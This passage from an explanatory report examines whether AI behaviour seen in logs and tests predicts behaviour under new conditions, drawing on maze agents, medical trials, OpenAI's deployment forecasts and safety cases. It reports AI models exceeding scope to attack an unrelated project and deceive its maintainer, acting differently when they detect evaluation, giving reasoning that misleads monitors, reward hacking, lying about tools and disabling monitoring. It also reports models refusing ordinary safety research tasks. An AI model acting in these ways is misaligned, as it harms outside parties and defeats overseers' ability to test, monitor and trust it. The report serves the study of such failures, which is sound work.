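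The amount of variety needed in training seems to depend on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the area where it could appear. The agents kept relying on the corner until that area was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers part of an explanation. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so if the levels that separate two goals are rare, an agent can fail all of them and still have an almost perfect average. Training can instead minimize worst-case regret, the largest gap on any level between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that fails the separating levels has high regret on them, however rare they are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not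 when it approximately minimizes worst-case regret. In simple grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that minimizes worst-case regret.

Armstrong and colleagues used a different method, which collected images from 50 of the new levels, without any rewards, and produced two candidate goals. When a person picked the right one, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The method is proprietary, so the result is harder for others to check. It also required data from the new levels and one human judgment about what the goal was.

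### A model alone and a model with people

When a model advises people, unlike in CoinRun, its success also depends on what users tell it and what they do with the answer. Developers often test medical models by giving them complete written cases. Those results apply to a public service only if putting a person between the case and the model makes little difference.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that followed a plan published in advance and randomly chose which participants had a language model to help them. The models identified medical conditions far better on their own than members of the public did using the same models, so a high score for the model alone was a poor guide to the public's performance with it.

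A hypothetical calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of users mention every fact that matters, the model names the right condition in 90% of those conversations, and 70% of the users who read the right answer accept it. If nobody succeeds by another route, the success rate is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 38%

Someone grading the log might still give the model high marks, because a reply can be sensible given what the user typed, and the missing symptom isn't in the log. For pharmacists, the first and last figures might both be 95%, which would make the success rate 81%. A poor result with the public would therefore be as unreliable a forecast for pharmacists as a good result with written cases.

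Comparing a model alone with a model used by people changes at least two things at once: who writes the input and who makes the final decision. To separate them, researchers could give the model the full case in one group and leave the decision to the participant, then have participants in another group describe the case and score the model's own answer. A developer would need this information to decide whether to improve the questions the assistant asks or the way it presents its conclusions.

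#### Limits of trials with people

Such trials are called *human uplift studies* when they measure how much access to AI changes people's performance. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials comparing people with and without a language model. The studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

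If a study of that median size has two equal groups, and about half of the participants succeed without the model, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points and would probably miss anything much smaller. Such a study can find a large gap between a model's score and its users' score, but it is far too small to certify that a failure is rare. Even if none of 55 users had a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

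Holding the model fixed is also harder in a trial than in a laboratory. A provider may update the model or its safety filters partway through, so that people in the same group receive different treatments. Of the nine challenges the experts described, Paskov and colleagues class only this one as specific to language models. They suggest using versioned snapshots, which are copies of a model that the provider does not change. People in the control group may also use AI tools when they are not supposed to, because the tools have become part of ordinary work.

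Most of the studies recruited people who were convenient to reach through partner organizations or social media. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't make either group resemble the hospital's pharmacists. Users' skill with AI also develops along with the technology, so a sound result from one year may not hold for the next year's users. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, offer little insight into how developers run their own trials because only one of the experts worked at an AI company.

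### Asking about an action and taking it

Many chat logs contain a model's opinions about which actions would be wrong. If those opinions are consistently sound, a developer may expect the model to act on them once it has tools. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, led to a direct test of that expectation.

In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it attacked an unrelated software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm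 resulted. The test had open internet access, and UK AISI had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to general releases, so the 21% figure applies only to those conditions.

#### How the replays worked

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the worst run at the institute. Whenever the working history of a long task no longer fits in the model's input, software replaces it with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary from just before a key step in the attack, edited it, and gave it back to the model. A simulator without internet access answered the model's commands, so nothing the model did could reach a real person.

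They first removed wording from the original summary that misleadingly described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. At each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, they ran the model 25 times, with up to 50 turns per run. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

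After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its attack rate stayed the same at every level of clarification, and with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 runs. That result gives 95% confidence that the true rate under those conditions was above about 89%.

When the researchers added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Unlike the facts, which had no effect, the ban had a large one. This 12% rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 31%, but even 3% would be unacceptable for an action that an operator had expressly forbidden. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would normally put such an instruction in the system prompt or the user's request, where it might have had more effect than in a summary.

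The experiment tested two invariances. The attack rate did not depend on how much the model had read about its target, which is an undesirable invariance. Agreement between the model's answers and its actions did not hold. In the runs that included all 16 clarifications, the researchers also interrupted the model after each turn to question it. The longer it worked, the more likely it was to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence had not changed. Questioning the model only at the start of a task would not have revealed this change.

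#### Other models and other questions

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said that it would hurt real people. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which did not attack in any of its 225 runs. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. They counted preparing a harmful action, as well as completing one, as continuing the attack. Every run began with an attack already under way, so the results don't show how often these models would start one.

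The replays compare answering with acting in the same long technical context. This is a narrower and cleaner comparison than one between a consumer chat service and an agent product, which differ in many other ways. Studies that test only agents can't make this comparison. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by models working as coding agents on AI safety research, but two Claude models often refused the tasks. Without the same requests in chat, nobody can tell whether the tools and the setting made those models more likely to refuse.

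Bad behavior can also fail to carry over to new conditions. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a forum post, describes a model that learned in training to earn high scores through unintended shortcuts. The model sometimes found new shortcuts in unfamiliar environments, but the habit spread very little beyond situations that offered easy success, and the model did not become misaligned more broadly. A developer that found the shortcuts in its logs and expected misconduct everywhere would have been too pessimistic about this model.

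#### What a monitor would have read

The replays also revealed a problem with the logs. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that in runs where a model attacked, it mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was not. In 90% of answers, for instance, it cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a staged target, although many human programmers use such assistants.

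Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favored conclusions that let a model finish its task. They had no access to the training data and describe their evidence for this cause as relatively indirect.

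A grader that reads a model's reasoning may accept the model's justification for its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the reasoning made the actions look legitimate. For that kind of failure, a logged rate of zero could result from the model giving the grader a plausible excuse.

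### Signs of a test

To test whether the incident was a one-off, the same team had models attempt 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the challenge. When a model stopped short of doing so, they read its reasoning to learn why.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
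| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean record. By the rule of three, 500 clean runs put GPT-5.5's rate below 0.6% if the runs are independent, and below 3% if only the 100 scenarios count as independent. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not find a way through. When replays began with a way already open, it often continued the attack. Its clean record depended on how hard the attacks were, so a new tool or a weaker barrier could end it. Opus 5.5 gave reasons that should still apply if attacks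 became easier.

The newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, were much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement reflects better conduct and how much reflects better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do on a network it believed to be real, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

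#### One record, several policies

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this problem. Let r be the regime, either evaluation or deployment, and let x be what the evaluator regards as the task. A model's policy may have the form π(a | x, r), in which the action a depends on both. A policy that complies in both regimes and one that complies only in evaluation produce the same evaluation record, however long it is, so the record cannot show which policy a model follows.

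The second policy requires a cue that lets the model tell the regimes apart, such as the format of a prompt, the tools available, or whether the conversation has a history. Santos-Grueiro calls this information *regime leakage*. Harder and more varied tests don't remove such cues and may add new ones. Santos-Grueiro derives an upper limit on how much behavior can differ between regimes, based on how much information about the regime reaches the internal states that determine the model's actions.

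A simple version of such a limit is easy to derive. Suppose a model's choice depends only on an internal state z, and the same tasks occur equally often in both regimes. Let A be the accuracy of the best possible guess at the regime from z, when half of the cases come from each. Then the two failure rates satisfy

|p_deployment − p_evaluation| ≤ 2A − 1

If nobody could do better than a coin toss, A is 50% and the rates must be equal. If the best guess is right 60% of the time, the rates could differ by up to 20 percentage points. To guarantee a difference below 0.1 percentage points, A would have to be below 50.05%, and measuring accuracy that precisely would take almost four million examples. Even then, the researchers would have measured only the guessing method they tried, and a better one might exist.

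The limit is an upper bound on the difference, so a model that recognizes every test may still behave the same way in use. The limit is useful because it gives developers something to reduce. Santos-Grueiro trained models to make the regime harder to read from their internal states. In experiments on flattering answers, planted triggers for insecure code, and leaks of sensitive data, this reduced regime-dependent failures without a measurable loss of usefulness. For the planted triggers, however, the failures stopped while the regime remained readable inside the model, and in some models increasing the training pressure made the failures disappear and then return. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes regime-dependent policies harder for a model to implement but can't guarantee that they are gone.

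The argument also applies when the two regimes are a monitored service and an unmonitored one. Deployment logs come only from the monitored service, so if the model can detect monitoring, a clean log is consistent with a policy that would behave differently without monitoring. An experiment can test this by removing the visible signs of monitoring from randomly chosen sessions while a hidden monitor still records them. If behavior changes, the assumption that it is the same in both regimes is false. If it doesn't, the developer has evidence only about the signs it removed, because the model could still be responding to signs the developer didn't notice.

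### How conditions combine

A single well-run experiment can refute the claim that a behavior stays the same when a condition changes. Langosco and colleagues could show that their agents' success depended on the coin's position without estimating how often coins move in the real world. Supporting such a claim takes more evidence, because each result covers only the values that the researchers tried. For example, the results from the nine levels of clarification did not indicate how strongly Mythos 5 would respond to a direct ban.

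Two changes in conditions can also have an effect together that neither has alone. Suppose the pharmacists' assistant causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 tasks when it can only advise and staff check its work carefully. Letting it enter prescriptions itself doesn't change the rate if staff still check carefully, because they catch its mistakes. Careless checking doesn't change the rate either if the assistant can still only advise, because the person who types in the prescription notices the error. With both changes, the rate might be 40 in 10,000. A company that tested each change only separately would find no effect from either and could release a system that causes harm 40 times as often.

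The only general protection is to test the combinations. The hospital plan involves five changes: the users, their inputs, the tools, the oversight and the model version. With two settings for each, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, so testing all 32 combinations would take 96,000 runs. With four settings for each, there are 1,024 combinations, which would take about three million runs. That may be feasible with simulated tasks, but no hospital could supply that many prescriptions or find pharmacists willing to check them carelessly on purpose to test weaker oversight.

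Engineers often test every pair of settings rather than every combination. For five conditions with two settings each, six well-chosen combinations include every pair, which reduces the work from 96,000 runs to 18,000. This assumes that no serious failure needs three conditions at once. In the July incident, the safeguards were off, the internet connection was open, and a summary had described real people as simulated. The replays changed only the summary and left the safeguards off, so they can't show whether Mythos 5 would have attacked with the safeguards on, or whether the summary's wording would then have mattered more.

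## Forecasts made from logs, checked after release

The experiments with CoinRun and Mythos 5 held a model fixed and changed its conditions. When a developer releases a new model, the model changes but the users and the product may stay much the same. Logs have their best record of predicting behavior in this second case. OpenAI has used old conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real traffic.

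### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Williams and colleagues call the method Deployment Simulation. Suppose OpenAI wants to replace model Y with model X. The team picks user messages at random from Y's traffic. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, and model X writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. The team then freezes grading instructions for each kind, and a language model applies them to the replies. The share of bad replies is the forecast. If OpenAI releases X, the team applies the same instructions to X's real replies and compares the resulting rate with the forecast.

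Write h for an opening and P_Y(h) for how often it occurs while Y is in use. The forecast is then

Σ P(bad reply | h, do(model = X)) × P_Y(h)

The do() marks swapping the model as an intervention. Y's log contains only Y's replies, so the team runs X to learn how it replies. The method therefore goes beyond passive monitoring, and its successes are mainly evidence that logs are a good source of realistic inputs. Because X writes its own replies, the method also avoids the importance weights that collapse over long tasks.

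The forecast has to take its mix of openings from the log, where they follow P_Y(h). After release they follow P_X(h), which may differ because people may ask X different things and X will have written the earlier replies in its own conversations. The forecast assumes that this change makes little difference. It also covers only one reply per conversation, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

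### Large changes between models

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviors, of which eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine included inventing facts and lying about tools.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved its software, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes on April 21. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team made after the model was in use but without knowing the outcomes.

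Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across the 60 forecasts for these three models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5×. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

A release decision may depend more on whether a behavior will become more common. OpenAI's existing evidence on this came from Challenging Prompts, a collection of real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. It covers nine of the kinds of disallowed content, so there are 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7.

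Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the baseline predicted no change each time. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead is much smaller, with 9 correct out of 10 against the baseline's 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the baseline 9, both close to chance. The simulation's advantage is therefore limited to large changes and based on few cases.

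### The previous model's rate as a rival forecast

A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds because some of these behaviors are always common and others always rare. Assuming that a new model would behave exactly like the last one would also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

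Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast more accurately than the previous model's rates, but the data did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average error was no lower (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, where forecasts matter most, but for only three of the other nine. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, and for those the simulation's own bias made it less accurate than assuming no change.

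The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
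| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the study's strongest single result. Lying about tools became about three times as common, an increase that no amount of monitoring GPT-5.2 would have revealed, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate.

The last row has the largest error, a factor of 21. In 200,000 replies, there would be about 3 cases at the forecast rate and about 70 at the real rate, so chance cannot explain the difference. A developer that had promised to keep calculator hacking below 10 per 100,000 replies would have approved the model based on the forecast and then broken the promise.

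The simulation also gave better estimates than Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). But the team does not treat this result as confirmation, because it had corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release were closer than the baseline's for 7 of the 9, but this could easily be luck (p = 0.13).

### Software mismatch and changed conversations

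Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could replay it on openings from its own traffic. This let the researchers split each forecast's error into two factors:

forecast / actual = (replay on GPT-5.2's openings / replay on GPT-5.4's openings) × (replay on GPT-5.4's openings / actual)

In the first factor, only the openings differ, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. In the second factor, the model and the openings are the same on both sides, so any difference from 1 beyond chance comes from a mismatch between the replay environment and the real service. The two factors can partly cancel each other.

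The environment mismatch was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected. Even the company that built the service had not fully reproduced the conditions the model ran in.

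This is encouraging for OpenAI, because a developer can fix its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But the comparison was between two successive versions of one chat product, used by much the same public. The conversations had little chance to change, so their small contribution to the error is weak evidence of how much they would contribute if the users were hospital pharmacists instead.

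If the same grader also scores both the replay and the real traffic, any kind of failure it misses is left out of both results, and the forecast looks accurate. Agreement between forecast and outcome shows that the measurement is repeatable, but someone still has to check the grader separately.

### New and very rare failures

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replays can reveal failures nobody had thought of. The team found that its automated audit of GPT-5.1's replayed conversations would have caught the behavior before release. The behavior could appear in the replays even though the older model that wrote the earlier replies did not have it. But this was one fairly common behavior, and the team already knew about it when it ran the audit.

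For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. It had calculated beforehand that the audit should catch anything that occurred in at least one of every 35,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, and very probably at least 10. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behavior that appears at least 10 times. The main support for this assumption is again the calculator case.

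OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of dangerous openings and correcting for the bias. Forecasts of how the highest risk rises with the number of queries could also extend the method to rarer failures. Neither approach would reveal a failure that depends on a new ability if no old opening leads the model to use that ability.

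### Older public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. This public dataset contains one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

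The forecasts based on WildChat are the closest OpenAI's work comes to a test on a different population. The WildChat conversations were two to three years old and mostly short, and about 3% contained only a greeting. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on them were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which model had the lower rate of a behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

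Sheahan and Carroll found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the rates in real use. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11, which is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones but too imprecise for most safety limits. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking, a habit it acquired in training, about as often on these old conversations as in real use, even though their openings were written years before the model existed.

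The forecasts were far worse where people's use of AI had changed most. For six behaviors closely tied to work with tools, such as claiming to have finished a task or misreporting what a tool returned, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Some forecasts were very poor because WildChat contains very little of that kind of work. Its age alone did not make the forecasts useless.

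### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent is harder, because its next turn may include hundreds of actions that read and change files or contact other services. Those files and services will have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could also cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had originally given to agents based on GPT-5.4 and replayed them using GPT-5.5. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A second model then compared a real run with a simulated one and judged which was real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of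 the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A convincing tool response can still be wrong, so a more useful test is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehavior. OpenAI reports that when the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the simulated rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. The original run is also less helpful when a new model takes a different path, which happened in most early switches between models in Gonuguntla's forking experiment.

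#### Forecasts published at launch

OpenAI has since included such forecasts in the reports that accompany new models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains forecasts made from GPT-5.4 traffic and warns that the method is "still experimental" and sometimes has significant biases. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that nobody could fairly check those forecasts because the simulation software had changed too much.

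The harassment figures show how much such measurement changes can affect a forecast. In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the apparent improvement must come from changes in measurement. To check a forecast, a developer has to keep using the old measuring procedure after building a better one.

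The forecast for coding agents fared better. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of Sol. This is the best evidence that the method can work for agents, although some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol.

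For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 of Sol's, a drop of 53%. But searching for login credentials became more common, and that category might matter more than the total to a hospital that stores patient records. OpenAI describes these results as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

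### Whether the model notices the replay

Replays are useful only if a model treats them like real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a conversation came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional test sets, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified came mostly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

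The researchers also checked how often the model explicitly stated in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones, and 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming. On both measures, the replays were far closer to real use than the conventional tests.

These results bear on the limit derived earlier, under which a model that cannot tell two settings apart must fail equally often in both. Using GPT-5.2's answers to tell real conversations from replayed ones would give the correct result about half the time. But the researchers asked whether each conversation looked like a test, and a model could notice signs of a replay that its answers to this question would not reveal.

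The match was worse for coding agents. In the replay of internal tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. This comparison is rough because the original runs came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That check cannot remove cases where the awareness did not appear in the written reasoning.

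### A sepsis model at a new hospital

OpenAI's forecasts covered only its own products. In an older case from medicine, a prediction system was used at an institution that had not developed it. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, had sold hundreds of American hospitals a model that warns of sepsis. Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its own documents. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk rating than one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

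In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a validation of the model based on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its score was 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

The study doesn't show which change caused the drop. The patients and the hospital's routines were different, and some of the drop may come from measurement because the definition of sepsis also differed. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A later study at Michigan found that the original model did much worse when researchers counted only its predictions from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Some of its apparent predictive accuracy had come from signs that doctors were already treating the illness.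 A hospital could not rely on those signs if it used the model to prompt earlier treatment.

Nobody had replayed Michigan's patient records through the model and published a forecast before hospitals adopted it, so this case is not a direct counterexample to Deployment Simulation. If Epic had done this, it could have discovered the lower score before the first alert. The comparison supports replaying a system on records from the place where people will use it, rather than relying on a score from somewhere else.

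### Which changes the forecasts have faced

OpenAI's forecasts have been most reliable when the model changed and the service around it stayed much the same. They were useful for predicting large changes in ordinary chat behavior, and one forecast for coding agents agreed with later monitoring. They also remained useful despite the normal changes in what people ask from one release to the next. Forecasts made from conversations several years old still gave rough estimates for ordinary chat, but not for work with tools.

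If the company with the pharmacists' assistant wanted to give the public a newer model, it could therefore replay a sample of last month's conversations and learn a good deal. Moving to a hospital would involve changes that these studies did not test, including business accounts and attached files, which their chat data did not include. The coding agents used kinds of tools that their predecessors had already used, and their users were OpenAI employees. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", such as giving a chat assistant the power to enter prescriptions.

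The studies also graded only what the model wrote or did, not whether the people overseeing it would catch its mistakes.

The company could still use the method by collecting openings from a small pilot in one hospital and replaying each candidate model on them. It could then publish a forecast for a second hospital before starting there, with the grading instructions already fixed. If several forecasts came true, the company would have direct evidence that its results carry over between hospitals. If one failed, the company could replay the model on the second hospital's openings to find out whether the questions had changed or the software had behaved differently.

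## How a safety case should state what it assumes about new conditions

When the company decides whether its assistant may enter prescriptions, it could have a year of chat logs, a pilot in one hospital, a few thousand runs in a test system and one or two correct forecasts. Someone has to judge whether this evidence is enough. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms set out such judgments in a safety case, and AI developers have started to do the same.

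A safety case begins with a claim, for example that fewer than 2 in every 10,000 tasks will end with a wrong prescription reaching a patient. The author splits the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or a log. The argument also needs assumptions, which the author relies on without proving. A defeater is a reason the argument may fail.

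If a patient receives a wrong dose, that is direct evidence against the claim, which engineers call a rebutting defeater. If the grader turns out to miss a tenth of all failures, the evidence is weaker than it looked, which is an undermining defeater. A log can also be accurate but cover different people and tasks from those in the claim. Engineers call this an undercutting defeater because it breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. It is easy to overlook because every number in the document may be correct.

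A transport assumption is an explicit claim that a named mechanism or distribution is the same in source and target, or differs by no more than a given amount. "Pharmacists will catch at least 85% of the assistant's wrong entries until August" is an assumption that someone can test, whereas "Pharmacists may check less carefully over time" is a threat that nobody will dispute.

### Anthropic's table of conditions

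Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an unusually explicit example. It argues that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument relied on the model's weakness at long tasks, its inability to cover its tracks, its apparent lack of stable dangerous goals, and the monitoring and security around it.

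Anthropic wanted an argument it could apply to later models, so it left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's own deployment. It then listed 13 things the argument depended on and, for each one, an event that would cast doubt on it. The table paraphrases five of them.

| What the argument depends on | An event that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every model in wide use | Anthropic widely deploys a newly fine-tuned model |
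| New abilities have not made the audit ineffective | Reasoning improves by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress |
| Many people can see what the model does | A model works in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behavior |
| Progress is gradual | A new model gets at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic cannot stop it |

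Opus 4.1 met the conditions after a lighter audit. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, because Sonnet was more capable and both were more aware of being tested. Anthropic had released both before it finalized the document, so the argument did not cover its newest models when it was published. An outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, distinguishes the claim about Opus 4 and 4.1 from the claim about future models within the stated scope (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

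The rows are close to transport assumptions, and some contain numbers, but none gives the size of the risk if the condition fails. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a numerical estimate. It would also struggle to observe some of the events, because outside customers can connect Claude to powerful tools without telling the company what those tools do.

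### What a quiet deployment is worth

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which is mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, gives deployment experience a more prominent role. People had used earlier Claude models very widely, sometimes for high-stakes work. If one of those models had consistently pursued a harmful goal, Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs, and it had seen none. Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and abilities, so it was very unlikely to have such a goal either.

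Anthropic noted that this argument requires a previous model with similar training that was not dramatically less capable, and enough visibility into that model's use, so it cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe. A model might also be so wary of detection that it does nothing suspicious for months, in which case its clean record would be poor evidence of its goals. Anthropic considered this very unlikely at the current level of ability.

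The value of a clean record depends on how likely monitoring was to reveal the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the earlier model had a harmful goal.

| Chance that monitoring would have revealed it | Suspicion after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

In the last row, the record changes almost nothing, however many conversations it contains. Anthropic did test its monitoring, and in one trial an automated supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks. For most employees, though, the supervisor was guaranteed to run on only a tenth of coding agents' changes and commands, although each time it ran it also read the earlier steps of the session.

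METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a companion report on the same model. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it worried that Opus 4.6 could recognize the alignment tests as tests. After seeing unpublished details of the training, METR also thought the model might have changed too much since Opus 4.5 for the older model's behavior to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It recommended running the supervisor on close to 100% of coding activity. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let it appear, which gives these criticisms some weight.

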